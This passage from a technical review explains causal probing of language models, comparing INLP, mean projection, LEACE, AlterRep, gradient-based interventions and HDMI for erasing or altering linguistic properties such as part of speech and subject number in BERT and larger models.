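Removing information about named entities or either kind of part of speech did clearly more damage than removing random directions. Removing information about phrase boundaries did no damage, although a linear probe could predict them with 83% to 85% accuracy. This is the clearest evidence in the experiment that a model can encode a property without using it at that point.

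Elazar and colleagues repeated the test with each target word masked, so that BERT had to guess it from context. Accuracy was about 57% before anything was removed. Removing coarse part of speech reduced it to 33.28%, while removing random directions reduced it only to 54.55%. Removing phrase boundaries now changed accuracy by up to 1.5 points, slightly more than removing random directions did.

The mistakes in the masked test suggest that INLP did remove something like part of speech. Accuracy on conjunctions fell from 78.01% to 4.28%, and on determiners such as "the" from 82.29% to 16.64%, but on nouns only from 42.91% to 34.26%. BERT often replaced grammatical words with content words, for instance "and" with "rotate" and "of" with "say". In 12,700 places where the correct answer was a determiner, a conjunction or a punctuation mark, it predicted a noun or verb 200 times before the erasure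 and 3,982 times after it. Random damage would be unlikely to produce such specific errors.

### Erasing from earlier layers

Elazar and colleagues also erased properties from lower layers and let the rest of BERT run as usual. With the word visible, removing coarse part of speech was most harmful in layer 11 of 12, where it reduced BERT's accuracy by 41 points more than removing random directions did. With the word masked, it was most harmful around layer 3 and in layer 12. Probes alone would not have singled out these layers, since with the word visible they could predict part of speech with over 80% accuracy in every layer.

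A small effect in a lower layer is harder to interpret, because later layers can restore what INLP removed. When Elazar and colleagues erased part of speech from one of the first seven layers with the word visible, a probe on the later layers was only 6 to 13 points less accurate than usual. BERT could have rebuilt the property from information that a linear classifier cannot detect, or from the surrounding words. So if erasing part of speech in layer 2 does no harm, this shows only that BERT can do without the linear encoding in that layer, and it may still need part of speech.

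### When erasure removes almost everything

The dependency result is the weakest of the six. INLP removed 738 of 768 directions, leaving at most 30 to identify a word from the whole vocabulary. Removing 738 random directions instead reduced accuracy to 12.31%, so only about 5 of the 87 points that BERT lost under INLP were specific to the directions INLP chose. Restoring the correct labels did not fully repair the damage, and Elazar and colleagues think the large number of removed directions is part of the reason.

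When the word was masked, INLP removed 820 directions, more than the vector has dimensions, and so erased all the information in it. Accuracy then was 4.67% for both INLP and the random control, so this test provides no evidence about dependency labels.

The number of directions removed affects every accuracy drop in the table, so the size of a drop can't be used to measure a property's importance. The six properties rank in the same order by accuracy lost as by directions removed. The effects may still be real, since a property that BERT encodes in many directions may well be more important. After subtracting the accuracy lost by removing random directions, fine part of speech has the largest effect, at 44 points, and dependency labels fall to fourth place. Elazar and colleagues declined to rank the properties because INLP removes a different share of the vector for each.

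This also weakens their finding that probe accuracy did not correlate with importance. They report a rank correlation of about 0.09, but with six properties, only a very strong correlation would be statistically significant. Raw accuracy also makes some properties look easier to predict than they are. A probe predicted named-entity labels with 93.53% accuracy, but always guessing the most common label would score 86.09%. Ranking the properties by how far the probe beats that baseline raises the correlation with the drop to about 0.77. The phrase-boundary result still shows that a probe can succeed on a property the model doesn't use, but the experiment is too small to establish that probe accuracy and importance are unrelated in general.

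### Mean projection and LEACE

A more precise eraser would remove fewer directions. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, proposed mean projection. For a property with two classes, it takes the average vector of each class and removes the direction between them:

**w** = **μ**₁ − **μ**₂

After this single projection, the two averages are the same. INLP instead uses a support vector machine as its classifier, which places its boundary using mainly the vectors closest to the other class. The resulting direction may poorly reflect where most of the vectors lie, so INLP needs more rounds. To remove gender from word vectors, it needed 10 to 15, while mean projection needed one.

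INLP did better than mean projection alone on a few tests of bias and word similarity, but Haghighatkhah and colleagues found that mean projection followed by random projections gave the same improvements. Much of the change INLP makes in its later rounds therefore seems to be random damage. This is harmful in amnesic probing, which aims to remove one property and leave the rest.

*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph et al., 2023), named after its method, least-squares concept erasure, proves that equal class averages are enough to stop a linear classifier from recovering the property. A linear classifier's average score for a class is the score it gives to the class's average vector, so if all classes have the same average vector, their average scores are the same too. For any convex loss, which includes the usual training losses, no linear classifier can then do better than one that ignores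 the vector and always gives the same answer. Conversely, if the averages differ, some linear classifier can do better than a constant answer.

Many transformations make the averages equal. LEACE is the one that changes the vectors least, measured by the mean squared distance between the old and new vectors:

**h**′ = **h** − **W**⁺**PW**(**h** − **μ**)

Here **μ** is the average of all vectors. **W** rescales the vectors so that they vary equally in every direction, **P** keeps only the part that correlates with the property, and **W**⁺ reverses the rescaling. LEACE subtracts the result from the original vector.

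To see how LEACE differs from mean projection, suppose the first number in a vector is 1 or −1, whether the noun is singular or plural. The second is the first plus 1 for singular nouns and the first minus 1 for plural nouns. The singular vectors are then (1, 2) and (−1, 0), and the plural ones are (1, 0) and (−1, −2). If all four are equally common, the class averages are (0, 1) and (0, −1), so mean projection sets the second number to 0, which turns (1, 2) into (1, 0). LEACE turns it into (1, 1), because it keeps the part of the second number that the first predicts. Both methods make the class averages equal, but the mean squared change is 2 for mean projection and 1 for LEACE.

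The guarantee concerns the classifier's expected loss, not its accuracy. As *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes, a linear score may still rank examples of one class above those of another when the class averages are equal. A few outliers can pull a class's average away from most of its members, so a linear classifier may still separate most examples of the two classes after erasure. Haghighatkhah and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in mean projection, and LEACE shares it because it also makes the averages equal.

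### Amnesic probing repeated with gentler erasers

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated three of the six original tests. The two new erasers, mean projection and LEACE, each removed at most one direction per class, so at most 41 for dependency labels and 12 for coarse part of speech. The table gives word-prediction accuracy when the word is visible, with the random control in brackets. Accuracy without erasure was 94.12%.

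| Eraser | Dependency labels | Fine part of speech | Coarse part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP, original study | 7.05 (12.31) | 12.31 (56.47) | 61.92 (89.65) |
| INLP, repeated | 8.74 (4.67) | 14.60 (4.86) | 72.95 (90.21) |
| Mean projection | 79.49 (93.98) | 65.39 (93.85) | 86.87 (94.05) |
| LEACE | 86.82 (93.71) | 70.96 (94.01) | 90.18 (93.95) |

In the repeated INLP tests, removing random directions did more damage than removing the chosen ones for both dependency labels and fine part of speech, which contradicts the original result for fine part of speech. This time INLP removed 765 directions instead of 585, so the random control also removed far more of the vector. The result is unreliable because it depends so much on how many rounds INLP takes.

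With mean projection and LEACE, random removal does almost no harm and all three properties pass the control. The conclusion that BERT uses dependency labels and part of speech therefore still holds, with better evidence than before. However, the effects are much smaller. Erasing dependency labels lowers performance by 15 points with mean projection and 7 with LEACE, instead of 87. Fine part of speech now has the largest effect, at 29 and 23 points.

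Dobrzeniecka and colleagues call the two new erasers highly comparable, but the dependency effect is twice as large with mean projection as with LEACE. LEACE changed the dependency vectors less, so some of the difference may be unintended damage from mean projection. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues present results from single runs but report that repeated runs gave similar numbers.

The new erasers also did better on the restoration control, with accuracy recovering to about 97% for all three properties, while with INLP it reached only 87.06% for dependency labels. This control is less informative than it appears, because the setup required changing the output layer before retraining. For dependency labels, that change alone reduced accuracy after mean projection from 79.49% to 0.24%. Most of the recovery from 0.24% must therefore come from repairing the output layer rather than from the returned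 labels.

They could not repeat the tests for named entities and phrase boundaries because the data were unavailable. They also expected little from these tests because INLP had not given clear results for either property. That reasoning is fair for phrase boundaries, but in the original study the effect of removing named entities exceeded the random control by more than 9 points. It is unknown how large this effect would be with a gentler eraser.

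Belrose and colleagues had already repeated the layer-by-layer test for part of speech. LEACE removed 17 dimensions, while INLP removed 360 and still did not fully erase the property. LEACE had a mild effect up to layer 8 and its largest effect in layer 11, the layer that Elazar and colleagues had also identified when the word was visible. In this replication, INLP had its largest effect in layer 6, but Belrose and colleagues consider that effect hard to attribute to part of speech because INLP removed so many dimensions.

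They then used LEACE to erase part of speech from every layer of larger left-to-right models. They started at the bottom and fitted each eraser to the output of the layers already altered, so that later layers could not restore the property in linear form. They measured prediction error in bits per byte of text, where lower is better. For the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, the error rose from 0.69 to 1.73, while erasing random directions left it at 0.69. SAL, an eraser similar to mean projection, raised the error to 3.24, so using it would have led them to greatly overestimate the model's reliance on part of speech.

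The results for Pythia are harder to interpret. In the 12-billion-parameter model, LEACE raised the error from 0.62 to 3.20, which is worse than the 2.66 obtained by predicting each token from its frequency alone. A model that had lost only part-of-speech information should still do better than one that uses no context, so erasing from every layer probably also pushed the model into states it does not reach on ordinary text. LEACE minimises the change to the vectors, but this does not guarantee a small change in what the following layers compute. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, still treats imperfect erasure as a confounder in amnesic probing.

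### Grammatical number from subject to verb

Word prediction draws on many properties, so it is hard to know how much each should matter. Lasri and colleagues instead tested subject-verb agreement, which BERT cannot do without the subject's number. They used INLP to erase number from the representation of either the subject or the masked verb, one layer at a time, and measured how much accuracy fell on the agreement sentences of Linzen and colleagues.

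Depending on the layer, the erasures removed 17 to 70 directions for nouns and 1 to 44 for masked verbs, far fewer than for dependency labels. The table gives the drop in agreement accuracy in percentage points. Layer 0 is the word's initial vector, before it has any information from the context.

| Erased from | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
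| Subject | 32 | 27 | 28 | 22 | 9 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Masked verb | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 29 | 33 | 23 |

Removing random directions lowered performance by at most 6 points in layer 0 and at most 1 point in any other layer. BERT thus depends on the subject's number in the lower layers and the verb's number in the upper ones. By layer 9, erasing number from the subject does no harm because BERT has already copied the information to other positions, although a probe can still read it at the subject.

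Nouns and verbs have separate encodings of number. The probe directions for nouns and visible verbs were nearly opposite in the first six layers and mostly perpendicular in the later layers. Lasri and colleagues suggest that ambiguous words may explain the opposite directions, since a form like "hit" can be a singular noun or a plural verb.

To test whether BERT uses these separate encodings, they erased the verb directions from the subject and the noun directions from the masked verb. Neither erasure did noticeable harm. This is a stricter control than erasing random directions, because the erased directions do encode number, but for the other kind of word.

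A probe trained on nouns and verbs together also predicted number almost perfectly for both, but erasing the directions it found had little effect at the verb. The probe was predicting the verb's number from directions that BERT hardly relies on, which is the kind of error amnesic probing is meant to expose.

These drops in accuracy show that BERT needs the encoding, but not whether setting it to "plural" would make BERT produce a plural verb. AlterRep tests this by changing a property's value instead of removing it.

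In layer 8, erasing number from the subject lowers performance by only 4 points, and erasing it from the masked verb causes no drop. This may be because other words in the sentence already carry the subject's number and pass it on to the verb in later layers.

Lasri and colleagues tested how information moves from the subject to the masked verb in BERT by blocking attention. When they prevented the masked verb from attending to the subject, accuracy fell by about 10 points at most, and blocking layers 6 to 10 was enough for nearly the full effect. When they prevented every word from attending to the subject, accuracy fell by up to 40 points, with the largest effect from blocking layers 2 to 8. Blocking any single layer did almost nothing in both cases, so BERT can move the information in more than one layer.

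Most of the information about the subject's number therefore seems to reach the verb indirectly. In "The boy that holds the keys", for example, "that" or "holds" could pick up the number of "boy" and pass it on. The attention test is less specific than the erasures because it blocks all information about the subject, not only its number. Together, the two experiments place the transfer between roughly layers 3 and 8, though Lasri and colleagues say they cannot identify the exact layers.

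## Changing a linguistic property instead of removing it

Erasing a property can make a model's predictions worse, but the drop may also reflect other damage to the representation. Setting the property to a chosen value allows a more specific test, because researchers can use grammar to predict how the output should change. In "The skater that the officers love is happy", the verb "is" stands outside the relative clause "that the officers love", so it agrees with "skater". Suppose a researcher alters BERT's representation of the verb so that it encodes a position inside the clause. If BERT uses this information as English grammar requires, "are" should become more probable, in agreement with "officers". Altering the representation to encode a position outside the clause should make "is" more probable. General damage is less likely to produce both shifts.

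### Correcting a recurrent network's state

*Under the Hood* (Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues, 2018) describes an early experiment of this kind, on the LSTM in which Lakretz and colleagues later found two number units. Probes were trained to predict from the network's internal states whether the coming verb would be singular or plural. In sentences where the network later predicted the wrong verb form, the probes were less accurate at the subject, before any attractor had appeared. The network seemed to have stored the subject's number badly from the start.

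Giulianelli and colleagues therefore ran the network up to the subject and paused it. They used probes to predict the verb's number from the hidden activations and memory cells of both layers, and calculated how far each prediction was from the correct answer. They then used the gradient of this error to move the activations a small step in the direction that reduces it, and let the network read the rest of the sentence.

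Agreement accuracy rose from 78.1% to 85.4% on natural sentences and from 70.7% to 75.6% on the grammatical but nonsensical sentences from Gulordava and colleagues. There were only 41 natural sentences, so the first gain amounts to three more correct answers. The second is better evidence, with 18 more correct answers out of 369. After "An official estimate issued in 2003", for example, the network gave "suggest" a slightly higher probability than "suggests" before the correction. Afterward "suggests" was more probable, mainly because the probability of "suggest" had fallen. The probabilities of the words between the subject and the verb hardly changed.

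After the correction, probe accuracy also stayed higher for the rest of the sentence, even for the gates, which Giulianelli and colleagues had not changed directly. However, they always pushed the network towards the correct number, so they did not test whether a push towards the wrong number would lower accuracy or whether a random push of the same size would leave it unchanged.

Millière argues that such corrections also help show whether a network represents grammatical number at all. On the philosophical accounts he follows, an internal state represents a property only if the system can also get that property wrong. Erasure can show that a network uses an encoding. If correcting the encoding improves the network's answers, that suggests the original encoding was wrong about the subject's number.

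### Choosing between two readings of a sentence

*What if This Modified That?* (Tucker, Qian and Levy, 2021) extended the gradient method from a single property to the structure of a whole sentence. It used ambiguous sentences such as "The woman saw the boy and the dog ___ falling". If the missing word is "was", the woman saw the boy and only the dog was falling, but if it is "were", both were falling. Both readings are grammatical, so a researcher can impose either one without pushing the model into an error, whereas an adversarial attack looks for a small change that makes a model answer wrongly.

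Their distance probe predicts how many links separate two words in the sentence's grammatical tree. To impose a structure *s*, they start with the model's original vectors and repeatedly apply this update:

**z**′ ← **z**′ − *η* ∇*L*(*f*(**z**′), *s*)

Here **z**′ stands for the altered vectors, *f* is the probe, and *L* measures how far the probe's prediction is from *s*. ∇*L* is the gradient with respect to **z**′, and *η* is the step size. The probe's weights stay fixed. The altered vectors then replace the originals, and the remaining layers run as usual.

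In a 24-layer BERT model, imposing the "were" structure made plural words more probable, most consistently in layers 6 to 14. The method also worked for "When the dog scratched the vet ___ ran", where the missing word could be an adverb such as "immediately" or a new subject such as "she". Using probes with several layers shifted the predictions more reliably than using linear ones. A powerful probe may learn to parse sentences by itself, without relying on anything BERT uses. If that had happened here, changing the vectors to satisfy the probe should not have changed BERT's predictions in the expected direction.

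A second kind of probe, which predicts each word's depth in the tree, was also accurate but had no consistent effect on BERT. A BERT model fine-tuned to answer questions did not respond consistently to either kind of probe. In "The smart women and rich men who were desperate bribed the judge", "who were desperate" can describe both groups or only the men, so the answer to "Who was desperate?" should depend on the structure. But the choice of layer affected the answer more than the choice of structure did. Tucker and colleagues took this as a sign, but not proof, that the model may not use syntax.

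### Redundant encodings can hide an effect

*When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?*, by Tucker, Eisape and colleagues (2022), offers another explanation for the negative result. A model may store the same information about a sentence's structure in two parts of a vector, and the probe may learn to use one copy while the later layers use the other. Following the probe's gradient then changes only the probe's copy, so the prediction stays the same even though the model depends on the sentence's structure.

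They found signs of such duplication in BERT. The first half of its layer-4 vectors carried an estimated 2.2 nats (a unit of information) about a word's depth in the tree and the second half carried 2.6, but the whole vector carried only 2.7. If the halves carried entirely separate information, the total would be about 4.8.

To make a probe use every copy, they trained it with dropout, which hides a random share of the vector's numbers at each step. With these probes, changing the depth encoding also shifted BERT's predictions in the expected direction. The question-answering model now responded to the imposed structure too, though more weakly in sentences with an ambiguous relative clause. Imposing the correct structure improved its answers to questions such as "The person saw the keys by the cabinet which was green. What was green?"

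Dropout may not explain all of the difference from the earlier study. The newer study also used a smaller base model and trained its probes for up to 100 passes through the data instead of 30. In this setup, the distance probe had a small effect even without dropout.

Two models fine-tuned to decide whether one sentence follows from another still showed no effect, but the tests were unlikely to reveal one. On the ambiguous sentences, both models always answered that the second sentence followed from the first. On another test, Tucker and colleagues imposed only the correct structure, and one model was already 99% accurate, so it could barely improve. Imposing the wrong structure would have been more informative.

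### How AlterRep works

Gradient descent can move a vector in any direction that satisfies the probe, which makes the change hard to describe. *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues, 2021) introduced AlterRep, a linear method whose changes have a simple geometric meaning. It uses iterative nullspace projection, the erasure method from amnesic probing, to find the directions that erasure would remove, then changes the vector along them.

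Let **w**₁, **w**₂ and so on be these directions, each scaled to length 1 and perpendicular to the others. A positive value of **w** · **h** means that the classifier places the word inside a relative clause, and a negative value means outside. The representation **h** is the sum of two parts:

**h** = **n** + Σᵢ (**w**ᵢ · **h**) **w**ᵢ

The null-space part **n** contains everything that the classifiers ignore. The rest is the feature part. AlterRep leaves **n** alone and gives all the feature components the same sign:

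**h**⁺ = **n** + *α* Σᵢ |**w**ᵢ · **h**| **w**ᵢ

**h**⁻ = **n** − *α* Σᵢ |**w**ᵢ · **h**| **w**ᵢ

The first vector encodes "inside the clause" and the second "outside the clause", whatever the original encoded. The positive number *α* sets the strength of the change. If **h** = (3, 1), the only direction is (1, 0) and *α* = 4, then **n** is (0, 1), **h**⁺ is (12, 1) and **h**⁻ is (−12, 1). With *α* = 1, **h**⁺ would be (3, 1), the same as **h**, and **h**⁻ would be (−3, 1), its mirror image.

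Every original classifier must now give the intended answer. The dot product of **h**⁺ with any direction **w**ⱼ is *α* |**w**ⱼ · **h**|, because **n** and all the other components are perpendicular to **w**ⱼ. This is positive unless the original component was zero. The dot product is negative for **h**⁻ by the same argument. This proof covers classifiers without a constant term. It concerns only the classifiers, so experiments are needed to test whether BERT responds in the same way.

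### Relative clauses and agreement in BERT

Ravfogel and colleagues studied five types of relative clause:

| Clause type | Example |
|---|---|
| Object, with "that" | The conspiracy *that the employee welcomed* divided the country |
| Object, without "that" | The conspiracy *the employee welcomed* divided the country |
| Passive, with "that" | The conspiracy *that was welcomed by the employee* divided the country |
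| Passive, shortened | The conspiracy *welcomed by the employee* divided the country |
| Subject | The employee *that welcomed the conspiracy* searched the buildings |

For each type of relative clause, they trained classifiers to tell words inside the clause from words outside it, and kept eight directions in BERT's 768-dimensional representation space. The training sentences included pairs like "My cousin that liked the book hated movies" and "My cousin liked the book and hated movies". The word "book" is inside a relative clause only in the first, so a classifier could not succeed just by recognising the word. All the verbs were in the past tense, which does not mark number for these verbs, so the directions were unlikely to capture verb agreement.

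The test used 1,750 sentences for each construction, with the choice between "is" and "are" masked. Ravfogel and colleagues changed the masked verb's vector in one layer at a time and measured the error probability, which is the wrong verb's share of the probability that BERT gives to the two forms. They made three predictions:

- If the subject and the noun in the clause differ in number, encoding the verb as inside the clause should raise the error probability, and encoding it as outside should lower it.
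- If the two nouns have the same number, or the sentence has no relative clause, neither change should matter.
- If BERT encodes all relative clauses in a similar way, directions learned from one type should also work on the others.

The results largely agreed with these predictions in the 12-layer BERT, but only in layers 5 to 8. Encoding the verb as inside the clause raised the error probability by up to 14 percentage points, with the largest effect in layer 7. Encoding it as outside lowered the error probability by at most 2 points, in layer 6, and the error bars overlapped with the original value. The error probability had little room to fall because it was only 8% initially. In sentences where BERT had preferred the wrong verb, the same change lowered the error probability by up to 16 points and reversed BERT's preference in up to 30% of cases.

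Directions from one type of relative clause also worked on the others, though less strongly, so BERT's encoding of relative clauses seems to be partly shared across types and partly specific to each. The changes had no significant effect in "The bankers knew the officer ___ nice", where the verb is inside an embedded clause that is not a relative clause.

Larger and smaller versions of BERT gave similar results. In the 24-layer version, the effects appeared in layers 12 to 17. In the four-layer and eight-layer versions, only encoding the verb as inside the clause had a clear effect, and changes along random directions affected the predictions more than in the 12-layer model. In the smallest version, with two layers, the intervention had no effect beyond that of changes along random directions.

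### Could general disturbance explain the result?

A general disturbance that made BERT less certain could produce part of this pattern. BERT usually preferred the right verb, so such a disturbance would raise the error probability from 8% towards 50%. In the sentences BERT originally got wrong, the error probability started above 50%, so the same disturbance would lower it. The two largest effects, 14 and 16 points, are therefore in the directions one would expect from either added uncertainty or grammar.

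To rule this out, Ravfogel and colleagues repeated the procedure with ten sets of random directions. The changes in error probability were very small and did not follow the predicted pattern. However, AlterRep multiplies the part of the vector that lies along a direction, so if BERT's vectors have larger components along the chosen directions than along random ones, the random control also moves the vectors less than the original intervention does.

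The two counterfactuals also move the representation by different distances. If a word outside the clause has a component of −3 and *α* is 4, encoding it as outside moves that component 9 units, to −12, while encoding it as inside moves it 15 units, to 12. This difference, along with the lack of room for improvement, may explain part of the gap between the 14-point increase and the 2-point decrease.

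The control sentences are better evidence against general disturbance, because the intervention on them used the same directions and strength. The error probability did not change significantly when the two nouns had the same number or there was no relative clause, although BERT may also get these sentences right more easily with a disturbed vector. At *α* = 6, and more clearly at *α* = 8, errors also increased in the control sentences, but by much less than in sentences with an attractor. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that such large changes may produce vectors too different from those BERT normally computes. Even at *α* = 4, every feature component is four times its original size.

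BERT therefore probably uses information about clause boundaries when it chooses the verb, but the 14-point effect does not measure how much it relies on that information, because the size of the effect depends on *α*. Even after the largest increase, the error probability averaged only about 22%, so BERT still strongly favoured the right verb overall.

### What a missing effect means

A probe could distinguish words inside relative clauses from words outside them with over 90% accuracy in every layer above the initial word vectors, but changing this information had the predicted effect only in the middle layers.

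BERT may still use clause boundaries elsewhere. Ravfogel and colleagues advise caution with negative results, because AlterRep changes a linear encoding and the nonlinear layers above it may transform the change in unexpected ways. The redundancy that Tucker and colleagues found could also explain a negative result. In the upper layers, the change may also come too late. Lasri and colleagues found that BERT moves the subject's number towards the verb between roughly layers 3 and 8. Information about clause boundaries would help select the right noun during that transfer, but would be less useful afterwards.

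Changing number itself may have a stronger effect. Hao and Linzen (2023), in *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, report that altering a linear encoding of number changes BERT's accuracy in predictable ways. The encoding starts at the subject and reaches the verb's position by the final layer. If the sentence has another cue, such as a second verb that agrees with the subject, number also spreads to other positions in the middle layers. They argue that the encoding of subject number determines the output, whereas numerically weaker results for other linear encodings show only that an encoding influences it. A difference in strength is plausible because the verb form directly expresses number, while a clause boundary only helps to identify the noun that supplies it.

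### An intervention without a trained probe

AlterRep and the gradient methods depend on a probe, which may use different features from those the model uses. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues, 2026) instead takes the direction of the change from the model's own output. Its method, Hidden-state Driven Margin Intervention (HDMI), works while the model is running and needs no additional training.

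For "The key ___ on the table", the researcher chooses "is" as the source word and "are" as the target. The model gives each word a score, called a logit, before converting the scores to probabilities. HDMI increases the margin between them:

margin = score("are") − score("is")

By default, HDMI changes the vector in the final layer. Each word's score is the dot product of that vector and the word's weight vector, plus a constant, so the margin of "are" over "is" has the gradient **d** = **w**(are) − **w**(is). HDMI repeatedly adds a multiple of **d** to the final-layer vector. For example, if **d** is (1, 0), adding it once raises the margin by 1. If "is" leads by 3, adding **d** four times puts "are" ahead by 1.

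Trying to raise only the target word's score can fail. If the weight vector for the target word "are" were (1, 0) and the one for the source word "is" were (2, 0), moving the representation along (1, 0) would raise both scores, but the score for "is" would rise twice as much. On agreement sentences from Linzen and colleagues, leaving out the source word reduced completeness, the degree to which the property takes the intended value, from 0.94 to 0.74 in Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

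With AlterRep, the researcher changes an encoding of the property and checks whether the output changes accordingly. With HDMI, the change is chosen to push the output towards "are", so a plural verb afterwards is not evidence that the model uses the subject's number. Khorasani and colleagues instead check the altered vector with separate probes. One tests whether the encoding of the subject's number has changed, and another tests whether an unrelated property, such as the number of another noun, has stayed the same.

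A reliability score from 0 to 1 combines completeness and selectivity (how well other properties stay unchanged). On the agreement sentences, HDMI scored 0.87 in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 0.89 in Pythia-70M, compared with 0.77 and 0.49 for AlterRep. Both models are newer than BERT, but neither was recent by 2026. HDMI was also best or tied for best on most of the other grammatical tests. On one set of sentences linking a word such as "who" to a gap, however, it scored only 0.63 in Llama, while a method that follows a probe's gradient scored 0.96.

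The comparison does not use AlterRep's original settings. Khorasani and colleagues set *α* to 0.1 or 0.5 and used 32 directions, whereas Ravfogel and colleagues set *α* to 4 and used eight directions. With *α* = 0.1, the vector (3, 1) becomes (0.3, 1) or (−0.3, 1), which is closer to erasing the property than to setting it strongly. The experiments also changed the final layer by default, whereas AlterRep's effects on BERT occurred in the middle layers. The scores show that HDMI can change the detected property with few side effects on the one other property tested, but not that it is better at finding where a model uses that property.

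A second version of HDMI looks ahead so that a word can adapt to a later edit. When asked to change "was" to "were" in "Today, he was upset", Llama also changed "he" to "we". This doesn't always work: when the requested change was from "his" to "her" in a sentence about a boy and his bag, the subject remained "the boy", although the next sentence began with "She". Khorasani and colleagues take "She" as a sign that the edit changed the encoded gender, but "her" was already in the text and could have produced the same continuation without any intervention.

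## Testing whether an intervention changes only its target

A changed prediction is evidence that a model uses a property only if the intervention fully altered that property and little else. Either condition can fail. Suppose a researcher erases a noun's number from BERT with a linear method, but a nonlinear trace remains and later layers use it. BERT still predicts the right verb form, and the researcher wrongly concludes that BERT doesn't need the noun's number to do so.

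The opposite error can occur with a classifier that predicts whether one sentence contradicts another. Contradictions often contain words such as "never", so an attempt to erase negation may also remove features that signal contradiction. Accuracy then falls even if the classifier did not use negation. Comparing the drop with the effect of removing random directions would not reveal the error, because the classifier does use the other features that were removed.

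### How a probe picks up correlated features

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) show that such damage can occur even under favourable conditions in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*. They assume that the concept to be erased has its own features, separate from the main task's, and that a linear probe could classify every training example correctly from the concept's features alone. The probe may still use the task's features because of how training chooses between equally accurate probes.

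A max-margin classifier, such as the support vector machine in INLP, places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples of either class. A classifier trained with logistic loss approaches the same boundary if the data is separable and training runs long enough. Suppose each person's vector has two numbers, the first positive for engineers and negative for teachers, and the second positive for men and negative for women. The men's vectors are (1, 1), (1, 3) and (−1, 3), and the women's are (−1, −1), (−1, −3) and (1, −3).

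A gender probe that uses only the second number is always right, and the nearest examples, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), are at distance 1 from its boundary. A probe that adds the two numbers is also always right, but its nearest examples are at distance 1.41. Max-margin training therefore favors the probe that adds them, although using profession doesn't improve accuracy. A correlation between gender and profession among the examples nearest the boundary is enough to cause this.

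INLP then removes the direction (1, 1), which turns the male engineer (1, 3) into (−1, 1) and the female engineer (1, −3) into (2, −2). A profession classifier that uses only the first number gave both engineers the same label before the erasure. Now it labels the man a teacher, so its output depends on gender when it didn't before. Mean projection and LEACE would also alter the first number here, because men and women differ in their average value for profession.

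Kumar and colleagues tested INLP on classifiers that had no reason to use the erased concept. For example, they trained a contradiction classifier on examples that all had the same value for negation, then used INLP to erase negation without changing the classifier. The erasure should not have affected accuracy, but accuracy eventually fell to chance whenever negation and contradiction were correlated in INLP's training data. Accuracy also fell below 60% on two tweet classification tasks, where the erased concepts were the tweeter's gender and race. Someone using amnesic probing would wrongly conclude from these drops that the classifiers used the concepts.

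Stopping INLP early can also leave a model more sensitive to the concept being erased. In an artificial setup where the main-task and concept labels agreed in 80% of cases, Kumar and colleagues edited the concept in the text after accuracy had begun to drop. The edits shifted the predicted probability by about 25 points, more than before the erasure. Kumar and colleagues also report failures for adversarial training, which CausaLM combines with a control task.

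A researcher can reduce the problem by balancing the probe's training data so that the concept no longer correlates with the task. This requires knowing which correlated properties to balance.

### Scores for completeness and selectivity

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) turned the two conditions into scores in *Measuring the Reliability of Causal Probing Methods* (later retitled *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*). They point out that earlier critics examined linear erasure, not methods that set a property to a new value. They also object that those critics tested whether a model could be retrained to use an erased property, whereas causal probing leaves the model unchanged. The second objection does not apply to the main experiments by Kumar and colleagues, who kept the task classifier fixed.

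Ideally, an oracle would report exactly what a vector encodes. Canby and colleagues approximate it with validation probes, which they train on unaltered vectors and use only to judge interventions. The scores compare a probe's probabilities using total variation distance:

*δ*(*p*, *q*) = ½ Σᵢ |*p*ᵢ − *q*ᵢ|

Let *P̂* be the probe's probabilities for the target property after the intervention. If the intervention sets a new value, completeness is:

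*C* = 1 − *δ*(*P̂*, *P**)

*P** gives the intended value a probability of 1. If the intended value is plural and the probe gives it 0.9, completeness is 0.9. For erasure, the goal is *U*, which gives all *k* possible values the same probability:

*C* = 1 − (*k* / (*k* − 1)) *δ*(*P̂*, *U*)

If the probe still gives singular 0.8 and plural 0.2, the distance is 0.3 and completeness is 1 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.4.

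Selectivity compares the probabilities for another property before the intervention (*Q*) and after it (*Q̂*):

*S* = 1 − *δ*(*Q̂*, *Q*) / *m*, where *m* = max(1 − min *Q*, max *Q*)

Dividing by *m*, the largest possible distance from *Q*, keeps the score between 0 and 1. If the probabilities change from 0.7 and 0.3 to 0.5 and 0.5, selectivity is 1 − 0.2 / 0.7, or about 0.71. With several other properties, selectivity is the average over them. Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two scores:

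*R* = 2*CS* / (*C* + *S*)

Reliability is the harmonic mean of completeness and selectivity, so it is low if either score is low. An intervention that does nothing is perfectly selective, but if the probe gave the original value a high probability, the intervention's completeness is near zero, and so is its reliability.

### The trade-off in BERT

Canby and colleagues tested six methods on BERT, using Linzen and colleagues' agreement sentences. They altered the masked verb's vector in the final layer so that no later layer could undo the change. The target was the subject's number, and the other property was the number of a noun in a prepositional phrase just before the verb, such as "keys" in "the girl with the keys".

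They trained the validation probes and the interventions on separate sentences. For the probes, they chose sentences in which the two properties were uncorrelated, to avoid the problem that Kumar and colleagues describe. The probes were small neural networks that predicted the subject's number with 99.4% accuracy and the other noun's number with 88.4% accuracy.

The table shows each method at the strength that gave it the highest reliability:

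| Method | Type | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Linear, sets a value | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Nonlinear, sets a value | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AutoAttack | Nonlinear, sets a value | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD | Nonlinear, sets a value | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| INLP | Linear, erases | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
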